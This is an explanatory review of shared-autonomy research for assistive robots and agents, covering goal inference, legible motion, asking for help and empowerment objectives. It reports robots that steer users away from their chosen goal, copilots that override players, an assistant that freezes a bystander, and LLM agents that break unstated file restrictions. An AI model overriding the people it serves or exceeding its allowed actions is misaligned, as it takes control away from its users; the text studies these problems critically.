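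But a better model changes how the robot helps, which changes how people steer and makes the model out of date again. They would therefore repeat the process, each time refitting the model to the old and new data together. The paper only describes planned experiments, so it does not show whether the process would stabilise with real users. Aronson and Short suggest treating the assistance as part of the machine that the user has to learn. This favours predictable help, even if a more complicated method would infer the goal better.

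### Why the robot follows a change of goal late

An assistant that accumulates evidence by Bayes' rule is also slow to notice when the user changes goals. Let L be the logarithm of the first goal's probability divided by the second's, and let d be the evidence per second, as in the formula for the waiting time. While the user heads for the first goal, L grows by d every second. If the user switches to the second, L shrinks at the same rate. In control theory, a component that adds up its input like this is called an integrator, and it keeps responding to old input until new input cancels it.

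Suppose d is 0.5 and the user heads for the first goal for 10 seconds. L reaches 5, which corresponds to a belief of 99.3%. If the user then switches to the second goal, the belief takes 10 seconds to return to 50% and another 2.8 to reach 80% for the new goal. An assistant that started without any evidence would need only the 2.8 seconds. The extra delay equals the time the user spent on the first goal, so it has no upper limit. The belief is a poor indicator of this delay, because it rises only from 99.3% to 99.99% while L nearly doubles.

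One remedy is to let old evidence fade, as Jain and Argall's model does. If L loses a fixed fraction λ of its value per second, its rate of change while the user heads for the first goal becomes

d − λ × L

L then levels off at d ÷ λ instead of growing forever. With λ = 0.2, the belief in the first goal is 90% after 10 seconds. When the user switches, the belief in the new goal reaches 80% after 7.2 seconds instead of 12.8. Even after an hour on the first goal, the belief would be back at 50% within 3.5 seconds of a switch.

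But forgetting makes it harder to tell similar goals apart. If d is only 0.1, L levels off at 0.5, and the belief never rises above 62%. An assistant with an 80% threshold would never help, however long the user steered steadily toward one goal. The belief can reach 80% only if λ is less than about 0.72 × d. The designer must choose between an assistant that responds quickly to a change of mind and one that can distinguish goals on weak evidence. Capping the belief, as Fu and colleagues do, limits the delay without reducing the evidence below the cap.

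During the delay, the robot keeps pulling toward the old goal. If α is above 0.5 and the robot's command is as fast as the user's, the user cannot move the hand directly away from that goal. The way the robot interprets the joystick can also restrict the user. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020) studies robots that learn what each joystick input should do in each situation. Such a robot could learn to turn every input into a movement toward the goal it estimates to be most likely, leaving the user no way to correct it.

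To prevent this, the researchers reward the robot during training for keeping the inputs varied, so that in every situation some of them lead toward each goal. *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (2021) tested this on simulated users who changed goals partway through a task. With the added reward, the users could overcome the misguided help and switch goals. The reward helps users resist the robot's help, but it does not make the robot recognize the new goal any sooner.

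A strong assistant also limits where users can go. It pulls the hand toward each listed goal, so any weighted sum of these pulls points into the area the goals enclose. Without user input, the hand drifts into this area and stays there. With α = 1, the user can then move it only by changing the robot's belief. This happened to the players in the bubble game. One of them first tried an old strategy and then "realized that I was not in control".

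### When the user gives way

The examples so far assume that the user's choice is right. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) consider cases where it is wrong. A user may steer toward an unstable grasp and drop the object, or stack something heavy on something fragile. Their robot tries to guide the user to a better goal, but follows the user's choice if the user insists.

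Their model gives each person a willingness to switch goals, written here as w. The paper calls it α, but it is unrelated to the robot's share of control. The person infers the robot's goal from its latest movement. If that goal differs from their own, they adopt it with probability w and otherwise keep their own. The robot doesn't know the person's goal or w, so it maintains a belief about both.

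It considers five values of w: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Suppose it starts by giving each a 20% probability, moves clearly toward its preferred goal, and sees the person keep steering toward the other. The likelihood of this response is 1 − w, so the five probabilities become 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0%. The average willingness falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

The robot receives a reward of 11 for reaching the better goal and 10 for the other. It loses up to 0.32 for each step in which it visibly heads for a different goal from the person's. The joystick does not move the arm directly in this model, so without this penalty the robot would always go to the goal it considers better. Ignoring later steps, the robot loses 0.32 by insisting for one more step and has a chance w of gaining 1, so insisting is worthwhile if w is above 0.32. On this rough calculation, the robot would insist at first and give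 in after one clear refusal.

Even a completely stubborn user (w = 0) does not always reach the goal they want. In the paper's simulations, some of these users started by moving straight ahead, which fitted both goals. By the time the robot inferred that they would not switch, it was already close to its own preferred goal and continued there.

In the main experiment, 51 people used a joystick to have a robot arm clear two bottles from a table. Each person first chose which bottle the robot should take, and the researchers then defined the other one as better. One group worked with the adaptive robot, another with a robot that always helped with the user's choice, and a third with one that always went to the other bottle. Everyone did the task three times.

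Of the 16 people who worked with the adaptive robot, 9 guided it to the other bottle in the final trial, and 12 did so at least once. Only 2 of 17 changed bottles when the robot followed their choice. The adaptive robot therefore scored significantly higher than the obedient one (p = 0.001), though lower than the one that ignored the user. People gave the adaptive robot an average trust rating of 3.9 out of 5, which was significantly higher than the rating for the robot that ignored them (p = 0.010) but not significantly different from the rating for the obedient robot.

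The experiment shows convincingly that a robot can get people to change their choice, but not that the change left them better off. The other bottle was better only because the researchers had assigned it 11 points instead of 10. If a participant had chosen differently at the start, the robot would have pushed the opposite way. Nobody was at risk of dropping anything, so the study did not test the unstable grasps that motivated it.

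The result for trust also needs caution because, with only 16 and 17 people in the two groups, the study could easily have failed to detect a real difference. The researchers had also told both groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, which may have made people more tolerant of being overruled and more inclined to give way.

Steering the user is easiest to justify when the user and the robot have the same goal and the robot has better information about how to achieve it. Someone picking up a bottle does not want to drop it, so moving the hand to a firmer grasp serves the user's goal, but choosing a different bottle may go against it. The robot's reward does not distinguish between the two cases because it depends on which bottle the robot reaches, not which one the user originally wanted. The penalty for disagreement also disappears once the user gives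 way.

The model also assumes that the robot knows which goal is better. If it is right only with probability q, and a switch to the worse goal loses 1, insisting pays when

w × (2q − 1) > 0.32

A robot that is right less than 66% of the time should therefore never insist, even with someone who is certain to give way. If it is overconfident about q, it will do the most harm to the people who yield most easily, because it treats their yielding as a reason to insist. They may have cared just as much about their choice as the people who resisted.

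## Showing the inferred goal and asking the user

When the robot starts to pull forward in the table example, a user who wants the cup has to decide what to do with the joystick. They can let go if the robot has inferred the cup, should resist if it has inferred the block, and should keep steering if it is still undecided. But the user cannot see what the robot has inferred, and its hand at first moves in much the same way in each case because all the objects lie ahead of it.

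*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with hiding the robot's guess about the goal. When the guess is right, people keep steering because they cannot tell that the robot could finish alone. When it is wrong, they notice only after the robot has visibly gone off course, which leaves them more to correct. Hiding the guess also removes the best available check on it, which is the user's own knowledge of the goal. If the user wants the cup but the assistant's list of possible goals omits it, the assistant can be 96% sure of the block with no internal sign of an error. A user who saw that figure would recognize the mistake at once.

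### Motion that reveals the guess

Liu and colleagues make the robot's motion legible, meaning that it shows which goal the robot has inferred. The robot scores each possible action by

score = λ × legibility + progress

legibility = log P(action | inferred goal) − log P(action | most easily confused rival)

Progress is the negative of the distance left to the inferred goal after the action. λ sets the weight on legibility, so with λ = 0 the robot takes the direct path. The probabilities come from the noisily rational user model, so an action is legible if a person heading for the inferred goal would be much more likely to choose it than a person heading for the rival goal.

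This is the earlier waiting-time calculation with the roles reversed, because the user now infers the robot's goal from its motion. If two objects are 10 degrees apart as seen from the hand and the robot heads straight for one, each centimetre gives evidence in proportion to 1 − cos 10°, or 0.015. If it instead veers 10 degrees away from the other object, the evidence is proportional to cos 10° − cos 20°, or 0.045, which is three times as much. Veering reduces the robot's progress by only 1.5%. When λ × β = 1, the formula gives almost exactly this angle.

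The method does not help with the cup and the spoon behind it. A small step in any direction brings the hand closer to both by almost the same amount, so a one-step formula gives the robot no reason to leave the line. Liu and colleagues did not test goals in a line.

In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot toward one of two targets only about 2 degrees apart. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and asked them whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred.

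| λ | Said the robot had understood | Named the inferred target correctly | Rating of the collaboration (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 54% | 4.25 |
| 5 | 96% | 96% | 7.00 |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 6.95 |

With direct motion, people did little better than chance at naming the target. Legible motion also significantly reduced their effort. Some found the robot too assertive at λ = 10 and preferred λ = 5.

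Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. With λ = 1, they rated its behaviour as more intuitive (8.3 out of 10, compared with 5.1) and put 27% less effort into steering. But the movement took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9, and every participant was slower on average.

Neither study tested what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. Liu and colleagues warn that legible, forceful help could make a wrong guess harder to ignore. In their system, α rises from 0.4 to as much as 0.8 as the robot becomes more confident and the hand approaches the goal. The robot takes full control when the user lets go, so if it has inferred the wrong goal, a user who misreads its motion and lets go leaves it to pursue that goal alone.

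### Screens, speech and resistance

A display can show the guess without lengthening the robot's path. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) added four kinds of feedback to VOSA, the camera-based assistant described earlier, and left its inference and blending unchanged. In two, a tablet showed either a box around the inferred object or boxes around all the candidates with their confidence scores. In the other two, a voice in the user's headphones either named the inferred object whenever the guess changed or read out every candidate with a confidence above 40%.

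Twenty-five people used each version to put groceries on shelves and to sort recycling. With each of the four kinds of feedback, the robot's guess was right significantly more of the time and changed significantly less often than without feedback. The robot inferred goals the same way in every version, so the improvement must have come from how people steered. The four kinds did not differ significantly on either measure, so showing the full belief had no reliable advantage over showing the single guess.

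It did not reliably increase trust either. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the single box raised trust significantly, and only in the sorting task (5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.6). For shelving, 52% of participants liked the full display best. Only 16% did for the more cluttered sorting task, where 48% preferred the single box. One participant said of the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers." Hardly anyone preferred the spoken confidence scores.

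Belsare and colleagues trained the object detector on the objects in the study, so the right goal was normally on the list. If the right goal is missing, a display still lets the user see that the guess is wrong, but the user cannot steer the assistant to the right one. The user then needs a way to turn the help off.

The arm can also signal its guess by how readily it moves. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, make the arm sluggish when the user steers away from the inferred goal. As long as the robot's confidence is below a threshold,

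resistance = d₁ − d₂ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the user's direction and the robot's. The constant d₁ is 2 in their study, and d₂ grows with confidence, which they define as the gap between the two highest probabilities. When confidence is at half the threshold, d₂ is 1, so the resistance is 1 toward the inferred goal, 2 at a right angle to it and 3 directly away from it. Above the threshold, the arm actively guides the user instead.

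Twelve people grasped stationery from a desk with this system, with ordinary shared autonomy, and with direct control. In some trials they kept one goal, in others they switched partway, and in others they went back and forth between goals. Ordinary shared autonomy did not noticeably reduce disagreement between the user's commands and the robot's. When people went back and forth, it did worse than direct control, as one would expect from an assistant that is slow to follow a change of goal. This system's guidance significantly reduced disagreement and completion time, and ten of the twelve people preferred it.

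Chen and colleagues attribute the drop in disagreement with the robot to better communication. But their method also applies its own force, part of which keeps the arm out of awkward joint positions. The study therefore cannot show whether people disagreed less because they understood the robot better or because it guided them more firmly.

### Making the next input more informative

A robot can also arrange the situation so that the user's next input reveals more about the goal. Hindsight optimization is not designed to do this, because it assigns no value to information. *Active Intent Disambiguation, Control Interpretation, and Arbitration for Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, 2022), a dissertation supervised by Argall, develops two methods for this purpose.

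Suppose the joystick in the table example controls one direction at a time. In the forward mode, a user may start with the same movement whichever of the three objects they want. In the sideways mode, they would steer right for the cup, steer left for the canteen, or switch back to the forward mode for the block. If the assistant selects the sideways mode at the start, a movement of 10 cm to the right is enough to raise its estimated probability that the user wants the cup to 96%. Otherwise, it may learn nothing about which object the user wants until they have finished moving forward.

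Gopinath's first method predicts how far the goals' probabilities would spread apart if the user moved in each mode, and selects the mode with the largest spread. Eight people tried it on a robot arm, using either a joystick or a head array, a headrest with three switches. They pressed a button whenever they wanted the robot to choose the mode, and had to do so at least once per trial. The method significantly reduced total button presses with the head array, but not with the joystick, where the extra requests offset the reduction in other presses. Completion times did not differ significantly, and the success rate was 92.5% with the method and 97.9% without it.

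Each request took 2 to 2.5 seconds to compute. Participants often asked for a mode and then switched out of it without moving, so the robot's choice of mode did not help. Gopinath suspects that they did not understand how steering in that mode would help. Participants overwhelmingly preferred having the method, but only four of the eight found it user-friendly.

The second method chooses a position as well as a mode, and measures the value of each choice by its mutual information:

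information = sum over goals of (belief in the goal × sum over inputs of (P(input | goal) × log₂(P(input | goal) ÷ P(input))))

The probabilities are for the position and mode being considered. The result is the average information about the goal, in bits, that the robot would gain from the user's next input. If the user would give the same input for every goal, the two probabilities inside the logarithm are equal and the information is zero. In the sideways mode, the user would give a different input for each of the three objects, so if the robot starts out considering them equally likely, the information is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

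This assumes that every input registers correctly. If 20% of inputs register as one of the other two, split evenly between them, the information falls to 0.66 bits. A single input would still raise the belief in the matching object from 33% to 80%. Gopinath includes such errors in the calculation, using measurements of each participant. He also subtracts a penalty for distance from the likely goals, which keeps the robot from moving too far from them to gain information.

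Nine people tested this method in 432 simulated trials, using a sip-and-puff device and taking turns with the robot. On its turn, the robot moved to the most informative nearby position and mode if it was uncertain about the goal, and otherwise moved toward the most likely goal. In the comparison condition, it always moved toward the most likely goal. The informative moves led to significantly fewer mode switches (p < 0.01), fewer turns (p < 0.001) and shorter trials (p < 0.05). Participants' ratings of their workload barely changed.

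People rated the new method higher at working out their goal but thought the comparison robot was better at helping them move toward it. A move made to gather evidence can look like a mistake to someone who only wants to reach the cup. The method also depends on its model of the user. A person who always moves forward first would leave the sideways mode out of habit, and the robot would count this as evidence that the goal is the block.

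### Asking when several options remain

The robot could also ask. If a question takes 5 seconds and a wrong guess wastes 50, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 10%. But this rule works only if the estimated chance is accurate, and language models can be confident about wrong answers.

Conformal prediction avoids this requirement. It turns a model's scores into a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate, even if the scores are inaccurate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that plan with a language model. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The model proposes four next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model scores all five.

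The robot keeps every option above a threshold, which it finds from practice cases with known answers. Suppose there are 99 such cases and the designer wants the kept options to include the right one 90% of the time. The threshold is the 90th-highest score that the model gave to a right option, say 0.25. If the plastic bowl scores 0.85 and nothing else reaches 0.25, only one option remains and the robot acts. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both remain and the robot asks which one the user means.

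The guarantee assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the 99 practice cases. The score of its right option is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being in the top 90. The guarantee still holds with a worse model, but more options stay in the set, so the robot asks more often. In a kitchen task, GPT-3.5 would have had to ask in 86% of cases to reach the target, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

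These robots often asked for help. A real arm sorting food with a target success rate of 75% succeeded in 74% of trials but asked for help in 92% of them. Without help, it succeeded in only 38%. A simpler method, which adds options until their total score passes a limit, had to ask at 72% of steps to plan equally well, compared with 58% for conformal prediction. In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks because of errors in seeing or grasping, which the guarantee does not cover. The guarantee also assumes that people answer correctly.

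If the model never generates the right option, no threshold can put it in the set. The extra option for unlisted actions guards against this only if the model scores it high enough when the right option is missing. The promised rate is also an average over all cases. If 5% of a person's requests are unusual and the robot gets them all wrong, it can still meet a 90% target.

The argument about ranks also fails when conditions change, for example when the robot moves to a different kitchen. *INSIGHT* (2025), which studies when robots should call for help, notes that the guarantee formally holds only if the practice cases and the new ones come from the same distribution. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) uses conformal prediction to translate instructions in everyday language into formal robot tasks. Its method still performed reasonably well on a very different set of tasks, but without the guarantee.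 The paper suggests a more cautious version that covers all distributions close enough to the original.

### When language-model agents ask

Software agents that carry out written instructions face the same decision about when to ask. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a necessary piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it at different points while the agent was working. In one benchmark of tool use, they measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded when the missing piece was the goal:

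| When the agent learned the goal | Success in at least one of three attempts |
|---|---|
| From the start | 80% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 70% | 39% |
| Never | 40% |

An answer about the goal therefore helps a lot early on but not at all after the 70% point, because by then the agent has done most of the work on a wrong assumption. An answer about which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway, but an answer at 90% left the agent worse off than no answer (25% compared with 33%).

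In 300 other sessions, the agents could decide for themselves whether to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through, by which point knowing the goal had lost most of its value. These sessions used office tasks from a different benchmark, so the figures for timing and value are not exactly comparable, but the agents clearly tended to ask late.

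Newer models still have trouble with missing information. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 tasks with different parts of the instructions vague or missing. Unclear goals reduced the completion rate by 57 percentage points. Unclear restrictions, such as which files the agent must not open, reduced it by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the restrictions fell by 73 points.

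The agents received no answers to their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the average result under complete instructions. By this estimate, answers would have let the agents finish much of the work they had left undone, but would not have prevented most of the violations. Most violations must therefore have occurred in runs where the agent asked nothing. An agent that lacks a goal often notices that it cannot proceed, but an agent that was never told of a restriction can finish the job without seeing any reason to ask.

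## Helping without inferring a goal

A question helps only if the user answers it and the assistant understands the answer. Some help is useful whatever the user wants, so it doesn't require a question. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot can clear a path without knowing where the person is going. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a general method called Assistance via Empowerment. The robot tries to increase the person's control over their surroundings, without a set of candidate goals or any belief about the person's goal.

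### What empowerment measures

Empowerment is the maximum mutual information between a person's sequence of actions and the state that results:

empowerment = maximum of (H(final state) − H(final state | actions))

H is entropy, the uncertainty about the final state, measured in bits. The first term is large when the person can end up in many different states, and the second is large when the final state depends on chance rather than on the person's actions. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose between action sequences, whether or not they would behave that way.

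If the outcome of every action is certain, the second term is zero and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. For example, a person in a 5 × 5 grid might have two moves. In each move, they can step up, down, left or right, or stay where they are.

| Situation | Cells the person can end up in | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the centre, no blocks | 13 | 3.7 bits |
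| In a corner, no blocks | 6 | 2.6 bits |
| At the centre, blocks on all four sides | 1 | 0 bits |
| The same, after a robot moves one block by one cell | 4 | 2 bits |

A robot that maximises empowerment will therefore free the trapped person, regardless of where they want to go. Empowerment counts only outcomes that the person controls. If the floor is so slippery that the person slides to one of 13 cells at random, both terms are 3.7 bits and empowerment is zero.

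Du and colleagues train the robot by reinforcement learning with

reward = general reward + c × the person's empowerment

The general reward covers things that matter for any goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of empowerment. Empowerment is very slow to compute when positions are continuous, so the paper also proposes a faster substitute. The software simulates a few random action sequences from the current state and measures the variance of the final states.

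This works best when noise is small and the same everywhere, because noise also raises the variance, as it would on the slippery floor. The variance can also be higher for a few distant options than for many closer ones. If a person can reach only the two ends of a 10-metre corridor, and each is equally likely, the variance is 25 and the empowerment is 1 bit. If they can stop at any of 11 marks spaced a metre apart, all equally likely, the variance falls to 10 although the empowerment rises to 3.5 bits.

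### The gridworld experiment

Du and colleagues first compared empowerment with goal inference on a grid, where a simulated person walked straight toward a goal but could not move the heavy blocks in the way. The assistant could see the person and the blocks but not the goal, and it could move a block to any adjacent open cell. Either two blocks trapped the person in a corner or four boxed them in at the centre. The researchers ran 100 trials with randomly placed goals and counted a trial as failed if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

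| Assistant | Corner: success | Corner: mean steps | Centre: success | Centre: mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two goals listed, true goal included | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two goals listed, true goal missing | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every cell listed | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |
| Variance of sampled final states | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |
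| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference worked better than empowerment when its short list of possible goals included the true one. It always succeeded, and from the centre it needed 2.57 steps, compared with 4.8 for empowerment. When the true goal was missing from the list, its success rate at the centre fell to 55%. Listing every cell ensured that the true goal was included, but the success rate was still only 50%.

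The failures began when the assistant, mistaken or unsure about the goal, put a block on top of it. The person walked up to the block and waited. Waiting gave the assistant no new evidence, so its belief stayed the same and it had no reason to move the block again. When the true goal was missing from the assistant's list of possible goals, it also had to divide all its probability between two wrong ones. An empowerment-maximising assistant would move the block away because the block restricts the person standing next to it.

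The step averages leave out failed trials, which makes some of them misleading. With every cell listed, the average from the centre was 2.27 steps, which looks faster than the 2.57 steps of an assistant that never failed. Counting each failure as 1,000 steps would raise the 2.27 to about 501. The averages of 2.57 and 4.8 can be compared fairly because neither method failed. Without knowing the goal, the assistant therefore took 87% more steps from the centre and 20% more from the corner.

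The experiment suits empowerment, since a trapped person needs to get out whatever their goal is. With a better model of the person, the goal-inference assistant could also have treated the waiting as evidence of their goal, because someone who wanted to go elsewhere would not have stopped beside the block.

### The Lunar Lander study

Du and colleagues then tested the variance measure with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game described earlier. They trained two copilots, programs that can change the player's inputs, one with the empowerment bonus and one without. Both could see the state of the spacecraft and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the landing site. The copilots practised with a simulated player for 500 games, then kept learning while each participant played 50 games with them.

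Participants landed successfully in 33% of games with the empowerment bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001). They also agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 out of 7, versus 5.55). Their ratings of how much control they felt were not significantly higher after correction for multiple comparisons. The copilot had learned to slow and steady the spacecraft, though some participants noticed they had less control over the side thrusters.

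The study did not compare empowerment with explicit goal inference. The copilot without the bonus had no list of goals and no beliefs about them, and had to learn from rewards how the player's inputs related to the landing site. The result shows that the bonus makes such a copilot more useful after brief training. A simple reward for flying slowly and level might have had a similar effect, but the study did not test this.

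The empowerment bonus also had to be small. Du and colleagues weighted it by c = 0.001 and found that with too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Landing reduces empowerment because a spacecraft on the ground can no longer go anywhere else. Suppose the unweighted bonus is 3 per step in the air and zero on the ground, and a landing is worth 100. Hovering for 1,000 steps then earns 3,000 × c, which exceeds 100 when c is above 0.033, ignoring any penalty for running out of time.

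The most basic objection to empowerment is that reaching a goal often means giving up other options. A robot arm that looks only a few seconds ahead has a reason to help the user pick up a cup, since the user can then decide where the cup goes, but no similar reason to help put it down. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a family that decides to have a child. They will have fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to hinder them.

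### Copilots that learn from rewards or demonstrations

The copilot without the bonus followed a design from Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A neural network receives the state of the machine and the user's input, and learns how valuable each action is. The reward has a known part, such as a penalty for tilting, and a part that depends on whether the user succeeded. An action is acceptable if

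its value − worst value ≥ α × (best value − worst value)

and the copilot takes the acceptable action closest to the user's input. Here α is a threshold and not a weight in an average, but its extremes mean the same as before. (The paper's own α runs the other way.) Suppose the action values range from −20 to 80 and α is 0.4. The threshold is then 20, so an input worth 30 goes through, while the copilot replaces one worth 10.

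Twelve people landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with this copilot than without it. It also helped four people land a real drone with its camera facing an assigned object. The copilot had the landing pad's location but not the identity of the object, so the user could concentrate on turning the camera.

The design has no list of goals, but it still depends on the user behaving like the player it was trained with. One simulated player only steered sideways toward the landing site and never fired the main engine. It landed in 46% of games with a copilot trained on the same kind of player, but in at most 10% with copilots trained on other players or on none. When the user's possible goals and behaviour were roughly known, as with a simulated player with slow reactions, Bayesian inference of the goal still led to better help than using the raw input.

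*To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trains a copilot without the reward or the training player. The copilot is a diffusion model that learns from expert demonstrations with the goals removed. It adds some noise to the user's action and then removes it, which moves the action closer to what an expert might do in that state. The more noise it adds, the less it keeps of the user's input.

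In one simulation, a user trying to reach the left of two goals got there in two of ten attempts without help. With a moderate amount of noise, the user nearly always succeeded. With the maximum noise, the copilot ignored the user's input and went left about half the time, as in the demonstrations. In a study with 17 people, the copilot raised the success rate in Lunar Lander from 1.8% to 32.4%.

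Yoneda and colleagues state that the copilot can help only if the user's intention has some probability in the demonstrations. In their physical robot test, people placed a disk on one of two posts. If every demonstration ended with the disk on a post, the copilot would tend to pull a user who wanted to put it on the table toward a post instead. As with the pretrained robot models described earlier, the training data takes the place of the candidate set, and a missing goal is harder to spot because there is no list to inspect.

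A copilot of this kind can also do harm when it is always active. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested one on a simulated arm that had to touch targets anywhere within its reach. An expert simulated user hit 18.8 targets per minute alone and none with the copilot, perhaps because the copilot could not infer the target's exact position. The paper's alternative lets the copilot intervene only if its action is better than the user's for every possible goal. With this rule, the expert again hit 18.8 targets per minute, and a user with noisy input improved from 1.6 to 3.3.

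Eight people also tried both versions in Lunar Lander:

| Control | Landed at the site | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% |
| Copilot always active | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% |
| Copilot active only if better for every goal | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% |

McMahan and colleagues describe their rule as goal-agnostic because it never guesses which goal the user has. But it needs a set of possible goals and an estimate of how good each action is for each goal. In the table example, it could correct a user whose hand drifts away from the cup, the block and the canteen. If the user were backing away to fetch something outside that set, the rule would mistakenly make the same correction.

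A long list of possible goals is safer when the copilot doesn't infer the user's goal than when it does, because each extra goal makes the copilot less likely to intervene. However, the copilot also makes fewer useful corrections as the list grows. When the researchers replaced the real goals with positions the arm might reach next, the noisy user still hit 2.9 targets per minute.

### Newer measures of empowerment

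The gridworld result for empowerment did not hold in harder versions of the same task. Du and colleagues' original benchmark had two blocks. When Myers and colleagues repeated the experiment with five, seven and ten blocks, the older empowerment method did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

Myers and colleagues instead use effective empowerment, which depends on what the person actually does. If someone chooses equally often among four moves with different outcomes, their effective empowerment is 2 bits. If they go left 90% of the time and split the rest evenly among the other three moves, it is 0.6 bits, and if they always go left, it is zero. This stops the assistant from protecting options that nobody uses, but it may also lead the assistant to neglect an important option that people rarely need, such as an emergency exit.

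The assistant learns to estimate this quantity from experience. Its reward, averaged over many interactions, is

log P(future state | current state, person's action) − log P(future state | current state)

The assistant's reward is high when knowing the person's action makes the future much easier to predict. In a simulated cooking game, the assistant scored 91 in a cramped kitchen, compared with 69 for random actions, 39 for a method that inferred the human player's reward, and 5 for the older empowerment method. The inference method scored below random actions, which suggests it was a weak baseline. A program played the human's part.

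Myers and colleagues also prove a link between empowerment and what the person achieves. Over a long enough horizon,

average reward ≥ (e ÷ β) × √(effective empowerment)

where e is about 2.718 and β is the rationality parameter. The proof assumes that the person is noisily rational, that they can eventually reach every state, and that their possible rewards are spread uniformly over all states. Real goals are not spread like this, since most arrangements of the objects in a kitchen are of no interest to anyone. An assistant could therefore do well on this average and still obstruct the one arrangement that the user wants.

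*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to an assistant that completes code. When a programmer types something predictable, the keystrokes have little influence on the result. The assistant should therefore write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice. In training, each completion continues while its combined probability, as estimated by a language model, stays above a threshold. If the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 90%, 90%, 90% and 30%, the combined probability is 90% after the first piece, then 81%, 73% and 22%. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant learns to stop after the second piece.

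Eighteen people solved programming problems with this assistant and with an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit. 78% of participants preferred the trained assistant (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained assistant's suggestions were also about half as long, so the study does not show whether stopping at the right place mattered more than being brief.

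This assistant doesn't explicitly infer the programmer's goal, but it relies on a language model's prediction of what the programmer will type. If the programmer has an unusual plan, the model may assign high probability to code that follows the usual one, and the assistant will keep writing past the point where the programmer wanted to do something else.

### Whose empowerment

A robot that clears one person's path may block someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant in a 5 × 5 grid with movable boxes. The assistant learned to help only the user. The researchers then checked whether the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. They tested 100 layouts for each set of abilities:

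| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost empowerment: assistant maximised user's empowerment | Bystander lost empowerment: assistant inferred user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives did not differ significantly in the first two rows, but goal inference was significantly worse for the bystander in the last two. To explain the 96%, Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal and used freezing to stop them. The other assistant already allowed for such movements, they suggest, because it calculated the user's empowerment with a randomly moving bystander.

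Maximising the user's empowerment also caused problems for bystanders. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stayed on the goal. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did not help the user. Any decrease in a bystander's empowerment counts as disempowerment in the paper, so the percentages do not show how much influence bystanders lost.

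The obvious fix is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. The researchers tested this in 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out. The bystander's empowerment increased in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user achieved significantly less. The sum also gives both people equal weight, and the mathematics does not determine how much a bystander should count.

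*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) adds that the standard measure of empowerment ignores people's limited rationality and whether they attain their goals. A user with a control panel of a hundred buttons may score very high on this measure, even if they cannot work out which button to press. The paper proposes an objective that accounts for these limits and combines the interests of several people. Its working hypothesis is that an assistant can be both safe and useful without knowing anyone's goal.

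### Combining the two approaches

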